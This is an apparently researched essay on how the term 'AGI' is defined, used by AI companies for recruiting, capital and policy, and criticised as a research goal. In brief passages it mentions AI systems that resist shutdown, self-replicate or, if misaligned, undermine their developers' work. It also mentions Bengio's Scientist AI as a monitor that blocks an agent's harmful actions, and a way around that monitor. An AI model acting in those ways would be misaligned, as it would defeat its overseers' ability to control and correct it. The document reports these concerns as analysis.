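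He found that the usual argument for arrival, that models already beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, mixes two standards. "Well-educated adult" suggests the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who require a match across all ten abilities. "Many tasks" is the looser standard of the performance-based definitions, and whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. Someone who hears the argument may think that a model has met the first standard when it has met only the second. A defender can reply that the first standard is too strict for a system that already does most of what such an adult is paid to do. That is a reasonable position, but it concerns which definition to use, so further tests of Astra won't settle it.

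### Moving the bar in both directions

People who believe that AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Researchers call this the AI effect. Once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler, quoted in The Decoder, summed it up as "AI is anything that has not been done yet". The historian Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern across the field's history. Chess was a standard example of human intellect until Deep Blue won, and critics then attributed the win to brute-force search. Programs that read printed text or recognise speech also came to be seen as ordinary software.

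Altman made a similar complaint when he told an interviewer that ten years earlier many people would have taken GPT-4 for AGI, whereas now they regard it as a nice little chatbot. He is probably right about how they would have reacted. But they would also have assumed that anything so fluent could remember a conversation from the day before and would not make up references, because a fluent person can be relied on for both. Once that assumption proved false, it was sensible to stop treating fluency as enough evidence of AGI. Chess also seemed like a test of general intelligence, because people who play it well are usually good at other things, but Deep Blue played it well without being good at anything else.

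Changing the test is reasonable if critics have learned that the old one was a poor measure of the ability they cared about, but not if they have only noticed that a machine passed it. ARC Prize wrongly expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines. It is now working on harder tests and declines to call Astra AGI. Although this looks like the AI effect, ARC Prize has not changed the rules after the result, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

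The opposite mistake is to weaken the definition of AGI until an existing system meets it. Musser observes that AI researchers used to redefine the boundary between machines and people to keep them distinct, while the leading companies now try to eliminate the distinction. OpenAI's 2018 Charter set the demanding standard of outperforming people at most paid work. At the Astra launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and treated skill with a computer as a reason to think that its era had begun. Using a computer is a broad and valuable ability, but it falls far short of the Charter's standard.

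Choosing the tests after seeing the results has much the same effect as rewriting the definition. A company could protect itself from this accusation by naming the tasks, the people the model will be compared with, the permitted tools and the pass mark before it trains the model. OpenAI could have started with GDPval, which a year before Astra came out had supplied tasks and professionals to compare a model with.

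## How AI companies use AGI as a stated goal

The leading AI companies have described their goal in general terms, which differ between companies and have changed over the years. Few companies want to set a specific standard that they might publicly fail to meet.

### OpenAI from the Charter to 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This argument gives a company worried about AGI a reason to compete to build it.

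Sam Altman restated the goal in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He described AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, without mentioning autonomy or paid work. He hoped for a gradual transition and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

On 26 April 2026, the day before announcing its new terms with Microsoft, OpenAI published a third statement, Altman's *Our principles* (2026). It mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the shorter Charter, and does not define the term.

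| | Charter, 2018 | *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, 2023 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AGI is | Autonomous systems that beat people at most valuable work | AI that is generally smarter than humans | Not defined |
| Main worry | A late race with no time for safety precautions | Misuse, accidents and social disruption | A few companies controlling superintelligence |
| Rival developers | Stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI, and help it | Refers to the Charter's promise | Collaborate with "other AGI efforts" when serious problems need solving |

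The biggest change is in how OpenAI would treat a rival. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2026 Altman wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other developers before going further. That could mean slowing down, but Altman specified no trigger, and OpenAI would not have to give up its own project. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain why the promise to assist a rival was missing.

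The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to become a more conventional company, lists the promise to help a rival as surviving the 2025 restructuring with the rest of the Charter. The promise seems hard to enforce, since OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close to AGI and shared its values. If Greg Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, the promise has lapsed, because nobody else can get there first. Otherwise, Anthropic is an obvious candidate for help, but OpenAI would first have to agree that Anthropic, one of its main competitors, was safety-conscious.

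OpenAI still uses the term. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. By the Charter's definition, a personal AGI would outperform its owner at most paid work, so they may mean something closer to a very capable assistant.

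### What the other companies want to build

Google DeepMind has used the term AGI since 2010, but not always with the same standard. Its April 2025 announcement of a paper on AGI safety described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper itself focused on Exceptional AGI, which performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he called it imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype, and said he preferred "powerful AI". He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. His definition is more specific than most definitions of AGI, and at least as ambitious. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell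 shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This is vaguer, because "advanced AI" taken literally would include narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta was working towards general intelligence, and admitted that he had no one-sentence definition of it. By July 2025 he was promising "personal superintelligence". Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he gave it the scientific aim of understanding the true nature of the universe, although he often predicts when AGI will arrive. The Chinese lab DeepSeek includes AGI in its statement of purpose, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called AGI the company's destination in a 2024 interview.

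### Hiring researchers

Relatively few people can do this research, and they can usually choose where to work. A company that aims at AGI offers them a harder and more important problem than improving advertisements. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 people. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces the email. In 2024, Zuckerberg told The Verge that it was important to make Meta's goal known because many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems.

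Pay could also explain why researchers joined these companies, and Altman's email also proposed startup-like compensation. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which suggests that the goal alone wasn't enough to attract them. But pay doesn't explain all the early choices. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, told *Wired* in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two to three times what he thought he was worth. The goal probably mattered more when only a few companies had it. Nearly all AI companies now state a similar goal, so it gives a researcher little reason to prefer one over another.

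### Raising capital

A distant goal with an enormous payoff can account for most of a company's value. Suppose investors think a company has a 95% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 5% chance of building AGI and being worth $10 trillion. Its expected value is $95 billion + $500 billion, or $595 billion, and 84% of that comes from the chance of AGI. If the company persuades them that the chance is 6%, its expected value rises by another $99 billion. Nobody can check whether 5% or 6% is right, so the company takes little risk in making a confident forecast that may greatly raise its value.

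OpenAI's leaders have openly linked AGI to investment. Altman said in 2019 that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn a return for investors. In 2025 OpenAI justified its restructuring partly by the need to "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". The clearest evidence that such a goal attracts investment comes from Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever began in 2024. It had no product or revenue and intended to sell nothing before it reached its goal, yet investors valued it at about $32 billion within a year. Sutskever's reputation must account for some of that valuation.

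Revenue explains much more of investors' interest in Anthropic. Anthropic says its sales reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. An investor could buy shares in a business growing that fast without believing in AGI, but would still have to judge how long the growth could last, which depends partly on how capable the systems will become.

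### Justifying losses and data centres

The goal of AGI can also change how people see a company's losses. If AGI requires vast amounts of computing, a company that spends far more than it earns looks like it is investing early instead of failing. In *Our principles*, Altman acknowledged that it looks weird to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". He attributed the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity, which he thinks requires cheap AI for everyone. This argument puts no obvious limit on losses, because the prosperity can always be expected later.

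OpenAI needs this kind of argument more than its rivals do. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that the company was still losing more than it made in June 2026 and that, according to the analyst Nate Elliott, it had few other places to look for the capital it needed. Anthropic had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand.

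Companies may be building computing capacity simply to meet demand. Every answer from a model uses computing power, so a company whose sales grow twelvefold needs far more chips whatever it believes about AGI. If orders fell, a company building for its customers would probably cut back, while one building towards AGI would probably try to keep spending on research and training. So far demand has grown too quickly to tell these motives apart.

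### Influence over policy

Governments want to hear from companies that are about to build technology that could transform the economy, and these companies know the most about how close it is. Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House to prepare for powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. More recently, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate leading developers and slow them down when necessary. Each proposal would give the leading companies a large part in designing the rules.

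AI companies might have had influence in Washington even without the goal of AGI. Banks and arms manufacturers have influence there without any comparable goal, and AI companies are now very large and sell products that armies and spies want. Anthropic's dispute with the US government suggests that the products matter more than the goal. The company would not agree to every lawful use of its models, because that would have included fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic's years of warnings about powerful AI had won it a hearing but did not keep it from losing government customers.

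### Giving staff a shared purpose

A common goal can help people in different teams make consistent decisions and put up with long hours. OpenAI deliberately encouraged its employees to share one. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that the company set employees' pay partly by how well they had absorbed its Charter, and made more senior people responsible for holding colleagues to it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they did not need persuading that the work mattered.

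Owning shares in the company also keeps employees together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. In their letter, they quoted the board as saying that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". They may have thought the board had misunderstood the mission, but the company's collapse would also have ruined a share sale they were waiting for, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

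Employees who take a company's purpose seriously can turn against the company. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic now faces the same problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, and on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, he spoke to a crowd of protesters outside its headquarters. Nolan's sources described a struggle to preserve the original culture in a company of more than 5,000 people. Money alone would not explain these departures, since people who leave a fast-growing company often give up shares.

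### What the companies tell investors

Executives can speculate in an essay or a podcast at little risk. But under US securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material false statement or misleading omission in its registration statement, usually without proving intent to deceive. Lawyers therefore cut promises that nobody can support and add warnings about any risk they can think of.

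Anthropic's filing of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models, which do a growing share of its coding and research, might undermine that work if they were misaligned. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

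These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are frightened, because the company has good legal reasons to include them either way. The tone is more informative. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the company for years, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

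The hopeful passages contain many of the promises people associate with AGI, but apply them to AI in general. In their letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself". On its offering website, Anthropic quotes them as saying that AI could greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Saying what AI "could" do is easier to defend in court than giving a date for AGI or claiming to have built it.

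Mowshowitz identifies the core of Anthropic's business as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's concession that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. These two statements are more useful for working out what the company intends than knowing whether it calls the result AGI.

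OpenAI also filed for a share offering in June 2026, but confidentially, so there is no public wording to compare. It published the promise of a personal AGI the day it announced the filing, but in a blog post, which does not carry the same strict liability. The closest public equivalent to the filing is OpenAI's (2025) letter to California's attorney general, who oversees charities there. The letter uses the Charter's definition of AGI word for word, not the looser one from OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawsuit.

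### The charge that AGI is marketing

Several critics think these uses explain why the companies talk about AGI at all. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AGI works as an argument to end all other arguments. If a machine that will cure disease and fix the climate is only a few years away, complaints about electricity use, working conditions or monopoly look petty. On this view, the companies get money and permits now for promised benefits that are always in the future.

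In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao argues that OpenAI's mission gathers talented people around a grand ambition and attracts capital while weakening regulation and dissent. She also argues that the mission is so vague that leaders can reinterpret it whenever they need to. The changes from the Charter to the 2026 principles fit her description well. In *MIT Technology Review* in 2025, Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. When a predicted date passes, believers choose a later one, and because AGI has no fixed definition, no result can prove them wrong.

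Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or using fear to sell its products, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Days after filing confidentially to go public in June 2026, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers agreed and the deal could be enforced. These conditions let Anthropic make the suggestion without changing its own work until everyone else signed.

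The best reply is that the founders held these beliefs before there was any money in them. Shane Legg was writing about machine superintelligence in the 2000s, when such talk could damage a researcher's reputation, and he and his co-founders started DeepMind years before language models had commercial value. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. An essay quoted in Molly White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* argues that Anthropic's safety justifications persuade people because the company believes them.

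The history refutes the idea that companies invented AGI to impress investors. It is a much weaker answer to Hao, whose argument holds even if everyone at OpenAI is sincere. Investors also select founders who believe in AGI. If founders who expect AGI soon raise the most money, sincere believers will end up running the largest companies even if their forecasts are poor, so their sincerity would not be evidence that they are right.

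A better test is whether a company accepts consequences that a pure marketer would avoid. Anthropic did so when it refused the government's terms, though that dispute concerned surveillance and weapons more than AGI. Its loss of old allies is harder to explain if its warnings are only marketing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". But Anthropic is still building the systems it warns about, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that it will not slow down on its own.

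### From AGI to superintelligence

The simplest reason for the newer word, "superintelligence", is that AGI no longer seems distant enough to be of much use for recruiting or raising money, since some people think companies have already reached it. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", a remark Not For Private Gain also quotes. He added that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

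Competition probably mattered too. Meta's models had fallen behind by 2025, and a promise of AGI would have made it one of several companies with the same goal. With superintelligence, Zuckerberg could offer researchers a goal that sounded new, along with very large pay packages.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had stopped it from pursuing AGI independently until late October 2025, and it announced its superintelligence team nine days after that restriction ended. The contract helps explain the timing, but not why Microsoft said "superintelligence" instead of "AGI", since by then it was free to use either term. Suleyman wanted what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning systems that stay within limits and solve particular problems, such as diagnosing disease. Such a system could be superhuman and still fairly narrow, more like AlphaFold than AGI.

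"Superintelligence" is no more precise a term than "AGI". For Zuckerberg it means a helper that knows its user well, while for Suleyman it can mean an excellent diagnostician. Altman has used it for something OpenAI hopes to build and, in *Our principles*, for something that a few companies must not control. The change of term also affects old commitments, since OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applies to AGI and neither of its 2026 statements extends that promise to superintelligence.

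## Whether AGI is a good goal for research

Whatever they call it, the leading companies are trying to build AI that can do nearly everything people can. They usually defend this goal with an argument like the following:

1. General AI systems would greatly speed up science and make people much richer.
2. Somebody will build such systems sooner or later, whatever any one company does.
3. The results will be better if careful developers are ahead of careless ones.
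4. Careful developers should therefore try to build general systems before anyone else does.

Sam Altman made much of this argument in his 2015 email to Elon Musk. He wrote that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Dario Amodei has made the fullest case for the benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

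The argument depends on some unstated assumptions. One is that the benefits require generality, because otherwise narrow tools could provide them with less risk. Another is that the companies making the argument are the careful ones, and that their entry doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel out the advantage of their care. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one would have a 10% chance. If the careful company enters and is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies cut back on testing and adds 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

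Nobody knows how large the effect of competition is, but the industry's history suggests that it is not small. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, and concern about safety at OpenAI later led to the founding of Anthropic. Both companies may have made the field more careful, but each also added a competitor.

### Six problems with AGI as a research goal

Some critics of the goal worry more about the quality of research than about catastrophe. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse, though they do not think AGI created them.

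| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same term and assume that they want the same thing | Journalists repeat claims about AGI as if everyone agreed on what it was |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context |
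| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about values as a purely technical one | Legg and Hutter offer a measure of universal intelligence without discussing the values behind it |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck determines which goals people adopt | Developers compete for top scores on benchmarks that poorly reflect real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Researchers call generality desirable without defining it |
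| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities and experts in other fields have no say in the goals | Journalists report that AI can replace experts without asking any of those experts |

If a company replaced "AGI" with a precise goal, such as a system that can do any computer-based job as well as the median person who does it now, the illusion of consensus would mostly disappear. That illusion has done real harm, as the dispute over the AGI clause showed. But people can avoid it without giving up the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves say that Morris and colleagues did so by setting out where the various definitions disagree.

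A precise goal would do less to prevent bad science. It would make failure easier to recognise, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to habits found throughout machine learning. For example, researchers often try many things to see what works, then present the result as if they had set out to test that one idea. They can do this just as easily when their goal is precise, such as detecting tumours.

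Generality debt would remain even if companies called their goal "powerful AI" instead of AGI, because it comes from the breadth of the system. The name is based on "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later. An engineer can test a program that reads chest X-rays under its normal operating conditions, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a system that is supposed to do everything. This is probably the best of the six criticisms, because it identifies a problem with building general systems.

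The other three problems could affect almost any ambitious goal. Measuring health, for example, also involves value judgements. Fashion also misled AI researchers when nobody was promising AGI. The industry once invested heavily in expert systems, which were narrow programs built from specialists' rules, while most researchers neglected neural networks for decades. Neural networks recovered partly because the available chips happened to be good at the calculations they need. The example of exclusion that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite is also narrow software, an image-recognition program that mistook Black people for gorillas. They say the fault persisted for more than eight years after people first reported it. Their point about resources is stronger, since even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power available to companies pursuing AGI.

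They recommend that researchers set more specific goals, pursue many different ones, and involve a wider range of people in choosing them. If researchers still want a single overarching goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". That goal is even vaguer than AGI, and it is close enough to OpenAI's existing mission that the company could adopt it without changing anything.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that some version of the AGI goal might avoid the traps. They still want to drop it, partly because people project utopias and disasters onto the word and use them to demand more power and money. They also think a single unifying vision conflicts with having many goals. A defender can point out that Google DeepMind built AlphaFold while it was aiming at AGI, so research on AGI and research with other goals can coexist. But they compete for the same chips and researchers,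 and a university that wants to try a different approach can't easily outbid a company spending tens of billions of dollars.

### What AI researchers prefer

Many researchers seem to share these doubts about making AGI the priority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people from its research community for a report on the future of the field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research; roughly a fifth were also students. Just over half were in North America, with about 20% each in Asia and Europe.

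The result is less decisive than it looks. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots, so the 77% may describe only a couple of hundred people. The two options are also compatible, because someone could want to pursue AGI and still insist on an acceptable level of risk, and few people would choose the direct pursuit of anything over an acceptable balance of risks and benefits.

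In other answers, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may have given AGI a low priority because they thought it was far away, and the agents of 2026 could have changed their minds.

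### The call to prohibit superintelligence

A separate objection is that the goal is too dangerous, even if it is clearly defined. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably.

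The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By early 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures. Futurism noted that Altman, Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman and Musk had not signed, although Musk had signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4.

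It is unclear how much of the companies' work the prohibition would cover. SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as a call to suspend AGI. But Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under that definition, a system that only matched the median professional would still be legal. However, if OpenAI's Charter means that AGI must outperform the best people in each job, the prohibition would cover most of what the company set out to build.

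Russell said that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the condition about scientific consensus fairly well, but not the one about public support. Under the Statement, superintelligence would remain illegal even if every scientist thought it was safe, as long as the public did not want it. The second condition is defensible, because a technology that could replace most workers raises political questions as well as technical ones.

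The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults along with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the existing, unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because the other 95% included people who were undecided or wanted lighter regulation. The 64% figure is better evidence, though it comes from an organisation campaigning for the policy.

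A broader coalition repeated the demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed. The declaration, whose text also appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, adds that developers must not build systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These limits do not mention AGI, so a regulator could apply them without deciding whether a system was generally intelligent.

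### Narrow tools and systems without goals

Most of these critics want a different kind of AI instead of no AI. Anthony Aguirre, who now leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in a single system. AlphaFold is highly skilled but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would let developers build powerful tools with one or two of these properties but prevent them from building systems strong in all three. Today's best agents already have all three to some degree, so his proposal would restrict products that people now use.

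Bengio proposes a system called Scientist AI that would keep the generality of AGI but remove the autonomy. One part would produce possible explanations for what people have observed and estimate how likely each one is. Another would use those explanations to answer questions, taking into account how uncertain they are. The system would have no goals beyond giving accurate answers. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and a company could use it to check an agent's behaviour. Before the agent acted, the company would ask the system how likely the action was to cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was too high.

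This might be much safer, but people could undo the protection by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out each answer, and reporting what happened. The combination would then work as an agent. Companies would have a strong reason to build it, because customers will usually pay more for finished work than for advice.

Defenders of general systems also reply that narrow tools are often worse. In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English. Yet no general model has replaced AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes, and the best chess players are still dedicated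 chess programs. The reply is convincing for mathematics, programming and office work, where skills carry over between tasks, but it does not show that every scientific problem needs a general system. Nor is it an objection to Bengio's proposal, because Scientist AI would be general.

Bengio disagrees with Amodei mainly about autonomy. When Amodei describes faster progress in biology, he imagines AI doing everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments, not just analysing data. If he is right that much of the benefit comes from delegating whole projects, a system that only answers questions, as Bengio prefers, would leave people as the bottleneck. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on a large research programme, so it is hard to say how much a society would give up by choosing Bengio's.

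### Whether restraint would hand over the lead

If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped on its own, its rivals would probably continue, and the company would lose most of its influence over them. That is a good reason for a developer not to stop alone, but a much weaker reply to the Statement's signers, who want a ban on every developer. To answer them, the companies would have to show that governments can't enforce such a ban, or that some important government would refuse to.

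They have some evidence for this. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in September 2026 when 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei then asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models, which is far less than a prohibition. Aguirre wants countries to act without waiting for a treaty. They would require companies to get a licence to develop a system and another to release it, stop work on AI that improves itself, and shut companies that break basic safety rules out of their markets. Losing access to Europe would be expensive for an American company, but it might accept the loss if it thought superintelligence was within reach.

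Many researchers also think AGI is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 51% agreed that it was, while 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI or give a date, so someone who expected it in 200 years could agree. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though only 5% did, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable.

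The link between inevitability and speed may simply reflect enthusiasm for AI, but the prediction could also be partly self-fulfilling, because researchers and officials who believe that nobody can stop AGI have little reason to try. Fletcher and Khan caution against treating the present course of AI as inevitable, because it reflects business models and political priorities as well as technical progress. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so governments could physically stop such projects, at least for now. The claim that somebody will build AGI is therefore mainly a prediction about what the American and Chinese governments will choose to do.

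Much of the disagreement depends on that prediction. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that advanced AI could help science, and Bengio said it could when he signed the Statement. It is less clear how many of the benefits require autonomous general systems and how long people would have to wait for the others. If governments can agree to wait, even a small risk of catastrophe is a strong reason to try safer designs first. If they can't, the companies' case is much better, but it still depends on careful developers reducing the danger by more than they add to it by competing. Replacing "AGI" with a precise term would not settle any of this. A company could accept most of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend about specific goals and still build the same systems.

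## What the word does to arguments about safety

The term "AGI" could affect how people outside the companies think about the risks, even if changing it would not change what the companies build. Critics say the term makes people expect a single dramatic arrival, draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and encourages countries to race each other. Any such effect depends on what people think the term means, and many have only a vague idea.

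### How well people know the term

Even specialists do not always know what AGI stands for. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. Only 63% knew, and the wrong guesses included "Amazon general intelligence". The sample was small, so the true share of attendees who know could be anywhere from about half to nearly 80%, but even the higher figure is low for such a conference.

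Morning Consult's *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up* reports that about three in five American adults had seen, heard or read something about AGI, at a time when two in three had never used an AI tool. People who have heard of AGI may not understand the term. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 survey that asked Americans when three kinds of AI would arrive, without defining any of them. The median answers were 2 years for AGI and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Respondents seem to have thought of AGI as weaker than human-level AI, although most writers treat the two as roughly the same. In the same survey, 63% supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, but it is hard to know what they wanted to ban.

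Pollsters get more useful answers when they describe the system instead of naming it. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full results of the poll that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence, uses the terms "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI" and lists what each could do. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though the description of superhuman AI included many researchers' view that this could take only months or weeks. If the word AGI makes people expect a sudden transformation, it probably does so mainly among the officials, investors and journalists who follow the subject.

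### A single moment or a gradual change

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against expecting AGI to arrive at a single moment. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists knew they had succeeded when they saw an explosion, and the bomb helped to end the war soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such clear sign of AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while other people saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect AGI to affect the economy immediately, because businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology. Electricity and computing took decades to spread. Annual growth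 during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%, but it changed the world because it lasted so long.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability, what a system can do when given a task, and power, what its surroundings let it change. A model might be capable of designing a medical trial, but it has no power to run one unless a hospital provides the patients. People decide how much power to hand over, so no level of capability forces them to lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's claim to have built AGI gives governments no reason to do anything new. Greg Brockman's announcement of an AGI era fits this conclusion, since it didn't change what GPT-6 Astra was capable of.

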